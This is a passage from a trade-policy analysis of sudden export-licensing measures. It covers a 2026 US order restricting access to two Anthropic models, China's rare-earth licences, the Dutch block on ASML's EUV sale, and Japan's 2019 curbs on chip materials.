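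It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer sends text to a computer that runs the model and receives text back, but never receives the model. Lutnick treated this access as a "release" of controlled technology, which contradicted the advice BIS had given on remote computing since 2009. Under his theory, BIS could perhaps have stopped Chinese companies from renting computing power in Malaysia by declaring the service an export. The November 2026 rule on those rentals did not declare them exports, so officials may have been reluctant to base a lasting rule on his June theory.

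A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). The American legal technology company, which has employees in Canada, argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the act, one of the few arguments available against a decision under ECRA. The government withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never rule on that argument.

#### How the controls ended

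Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his explanation that talks had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5, the model the Amazon researchers had tested, remained offline.

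On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained an additional filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It had also promised to give the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to share information about serious bypasses.

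Neither model has needed a licence since, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for this and offered no hearing or appeal. Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Anthropic's promises were formally voluntary, but it made them while it needed the government's permission to sell its best products. Nvidia and AMD were in a similar position when they agreed to pay 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales.

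Anthropic could still sell its other models during the 18 days, and it has not said how much revenue it lost. In the longer term, customers may trust American suppliers less. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Some of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Spencer Fane advises corporate customers to demand evidence that their suppliers could switch to another model.

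### China's rare-earth licences

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring a licence to export seven of these metals, or magnets containing them, to any country. It cited national security and the prevention of weapons proliferation.

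#### How delay stopped factories

Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets fell by 51% between March and April, according to estimates by the research firm Wood Mackenzie in Batteries International's *EV production facing dead end as China tightens rare earths grip* (2025). The firm found that imports fell by 58% in the United States, 73% in South Korea and 78% in India. Restrictions that seemed to be a response to American tariffs therefore reduced imports more in South Korea and India than in the United States.

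By early June, Chinese officials had granted only a quarter of the hundreds of licences that car suppliers had requested, according to the European suppliers' association CLEPA (cited in Daily Sabah's *China's critical mineral export curbs trigger global alarm*). Many of the other applications were probably still pending, since the requirement was only two months old.

Chinese regulations allow officials 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide an application, so a carmaker with a month's supply of magnets could run out before the deadline. Ford had to stop making its Explorer at a Chicago plant for a week in May, Energy Daily reported. In June the company's chief executive, Jim Farley, described its supply as "hand-to-mouth", according to Bloomberg's *Ford CEO Says Rare Earth Supply Is ‘Day to Day’* (2025). Several European plants and production lines shut, and Suzuki stopped making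 certain models because of a parts shortage. The head of Germany's car industry association complained to AFP that customs officers were slow to clear even licensed shipments (Fortune, 2025).

The magnets in a car cost very little compared with the car, but a manufacturer cannot finish the car without them. A licence requirement on a cheap component can therefore cost the buyer far more than it costs the exporting country. China lost only the magnet sales, while foreign carmakers lost the sale of whole cars.

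Washington and Beijing agreed in June to ease some of their restrictions on each other. Chinese magnet exports that month were more than double those in May, but still more than a third below those of a year earlier. Lutnick said in July that the decision to allow H20 sales to China again was connected to the agreement on magnets. If so, China had used its licence requirement for magnet exports to get the US to loosen its own for chips.

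#### The October rules and their American models

China went much further on 9 October 2025, when its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). The notice required foreign companies to obtain Chinese licences for trade between two countries outside China. It covered magnets, related materials and parts containing them if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. A German company selling a $50 component to Poland would have needed China's permission if the component contained five cents' worth of those metals.

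Several features closely resemble American rules:

| Feature | American rule | China's October 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made goods with controlled content | Usually covered above 25% American content, with lower limits for some countries and items | Covered from 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content |
| Foreign-made goods based on controlled technology | Foreign direct product rule | Covered if made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
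| Subsidiaries of listed companies | Same restrictions as the owner at 50% ownership | Refusal in principle at 50% ownership |
| Military users | Presumption of denial for many items and countries | Refusal in principle |
| Advanced chips and military AI | Case-by-case review for some chips | Case-by-case review for materials used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses |

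The timing suggests that some of this copying was deliberate, since BIS had adopted its own affiliates rule only ten days earlier. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* calls the Chinese version a direct response. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a ministry spokesman cited both the American rule and the risk of diversion. Mayer Brown also notes an important difference, that the Chinese measures covered many ordinary commercial goods regardless of any security use.

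Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but the two governments reached a truce at a summit in South Korea three weeks after the notice. China suspended the October rules from 7 November, and the United States suspended its affiliates rule three days later. The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, so they never took effect. China nevertheless obtained the suspension of an American rule in return for not enforcing its own.

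On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It now runs until 10 January 2027, as does the US suspension of the affiliates rule. The truce paused China's newer and broader controls, but it did not cover the April 2025 licensing requirements, which had stopped factories and remain in force.

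### The machine ASML could not ship

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest chip patterns. These machines are on an international list of goods with military uses, and ASML needs a Dutch licence to send one to China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had granted a licence in 2018 for a machine worth about $150 million. The Trump administration then pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale. The licence expired in mid-2019 before ASML had shipped the machine, and the government did not renew it. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

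According to Reuters, American officials had considered blocking the sale themselves but found that American parts made up less than 25% of the machine's value. They therefore had to persuade the Dutch to use their own licensing system. Dutch officials could block the sale by letting a licence lapse, without announcing a ban or publicly refusing an application.

The commercial cost to ASML was small because other customers wanted more EUV machines than it could make. Chinese companies also bought its older models in large numbers. ASML's revenue from China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to about €10.2 billion in 2024, or 36% of its total, even though the Dutch government began requiring licences for some of the older machines in 2023.

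The restriction has hurt China's chipmakers much more, because they have to print advanced chips with older machines. EUV machines are hard to replace. In December 2025, six years after the Dutch licence expired, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips.

### Japan's licences for South Korea

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that, from 4 July, exporters of three materials used to make chips and displays would need a separate licence for each contract with a South Korean buyer. Until then, a company could ship them for up to three years under one general permission. The materials were hydrogen fluoride (which cleans and etches silicon), photoresist (a light-sensitive coating) and fluorinated polyimide (used in displays). South Korea's manufacturers got most of their supply of these materials from Japan.

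Japanese officials said that trust between the two countries had broken down and that South Korea was not managing sensitive goods adequately. South Korea saw the measure as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. Japan denied this and said it had not imposed an embargo.

Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by more than 80% in July and to zero in August. Japan issued its first licence under the new system, for photoresist, in early August. Samsung and other South Korean chipmakers kept their factories running by using stocks and finding other suppliers.

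The effect on Japan's exporters lasted longer. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020, as Korean companies learned to purify more of it themselves. Imports of Japanese photoresist did not collapse, partly because the best grades were much harder to make. Japan lifted the special requirement in March 2023 after the two governments settled their dispute over compensation, and South Korea dropped its complaint at the World Trade Organization. But hydrogen fluoride sales did not return to their old level, which suggests that an exporter can lose a market because of a short interruption if customers can learn to make the product.

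### What the cases have in common

| Case | Legal act | Notice | Effect on sales | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | Letter to one company | None | None recorded to customers based in China in the next quarter | Licences from August 2025 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Letter to one company | About 90 minutes | Both withdrawn worldwide | Requirement withdrawn after 18 days |
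| China's rare earths, April 2025 | Public notice | None | Magnet exports down 51% in a month | Still in force |
| China's rare earths, October 2025 | Public notice | None for some items, 53 days for others | Foreign-made goods never affected | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| ASML's EUV machine | Licence not renewed | None in public | No deliveries to China | Still blocked |
| Japan's chip materials, July 2019 | Change in the type of licence | Three days | Hydrogen fluoride exports at zero by August | Reversed in March 2023 |

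In most of these cases, the government controlled something that buyers could not quickly get elsewhere. Licensing works well in that situation because officials need to watch only a few exporters and can decide case by case how much pressure to apply. It works poorly when other countries sell the same thing, because buyers can switch suppliers.

The AI models fit this pattern least well. A customer who lost Fable 5 on Friday evening could switch to a rival's model the same night, with some loss of quality. The order was disruptive mainly because it was sudden and because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. It gave Washington more leverage over Anthropic, which could not easily replace its customers, than over foreign governments.

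The governments also differed in whether they wanted their restrictions to last. Japan's requirement ended when its dispute with South Korea did, and China suspended its October rules within a month of announcing them. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China for years because the United States wants to limit what Chinese factories can make, and no single concession by Beijing would remove that concern. The chip controls began with a similar aim, but Washington has since relaxed them in trade talks and charged for access, which makes them look more like the Japanese and Chinese bargaining measures.

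### Did other governments learn this from the United States?

Critics often say that other countries learned from the chip controls to use licences as a weapon. The strongest evidence is China's October 2025 notice, which included a 50% ownership rule and extended Chinese controls to foreign-made goods. White & Case notes that this was the first time China had applied its export controls outside its borders. The regulation that allowed it took effect in December 2024, more than two years after Washington applied its foreign direct product rule to AI chips.

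But the basic method is older. Japan restricted exports of its chip materials three years before the United States sent its first letter about AI chips, using an existing distinction in Japanese law between general and individual licences. The 1988 GATT ruling on Japan's semiconductor exports also concerned slow licensing, although Japan had set up that system to satisfy an agreement with Washington. China interrupted rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat captain. It also limited rare-earth exports to all countries through quotas for years, until it lost a World Trade Organization case in 2014.

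The ASML case supports the criticism in a different way. The Netherlands acted under American pressure rather than imitating an American example, and it already had the necessary licensing system.

American practice therefore seems to have influenced the reach of China's controls more than the decision to use them. The provisions China borrowed for foreign-made goods never took effect. The licensing requirement that stopped Ford's factory simply covered goods leaving China, and many governments had used similar requirements before. China might well have imposed it in response to the tariffs even without the US chip controls, though those controls probably made it easier to defend as normal practice.

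#### China's draft controls on AI technology

In the most recent case, China proposed controls on exports of AI technology on 16 October 2026. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of another 26. China's commerce ministry described the proposal as routine and not aimed at any country. While the draft is under consideration, companies must register before they sell such technology abroad, license it to foreign users or come under foreign control, according to the ministry (商务部, 2026).

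Rong (荣, 2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that officials cited international practice. The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or if it ranked among the world's ten best. Published open-source technology would be exempt. The Biden administration's worldwide framework also set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for model weights and exempted published weights. The number had become a common benchmark in American AI policy by then, so Chinese officials could have taken it from several places.

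Rong also traces the proposal to China's own concern about deals like the sale of Manus. Manus, which had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. The draft would give them a clearer basis for stopping similar transfers, which they would have wanted regardless of US policy.

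On remote access, the Chinese draft is narrower than the American order of June 2026. It covers transfers of the technology but not ordinary use, so foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and online services. BIS had taken a similar position since 2009, until Lutnick abandoned it when he wrote to Anthropic. If China later restricts foreign access to its models too, the June order will be the obvious precedent.
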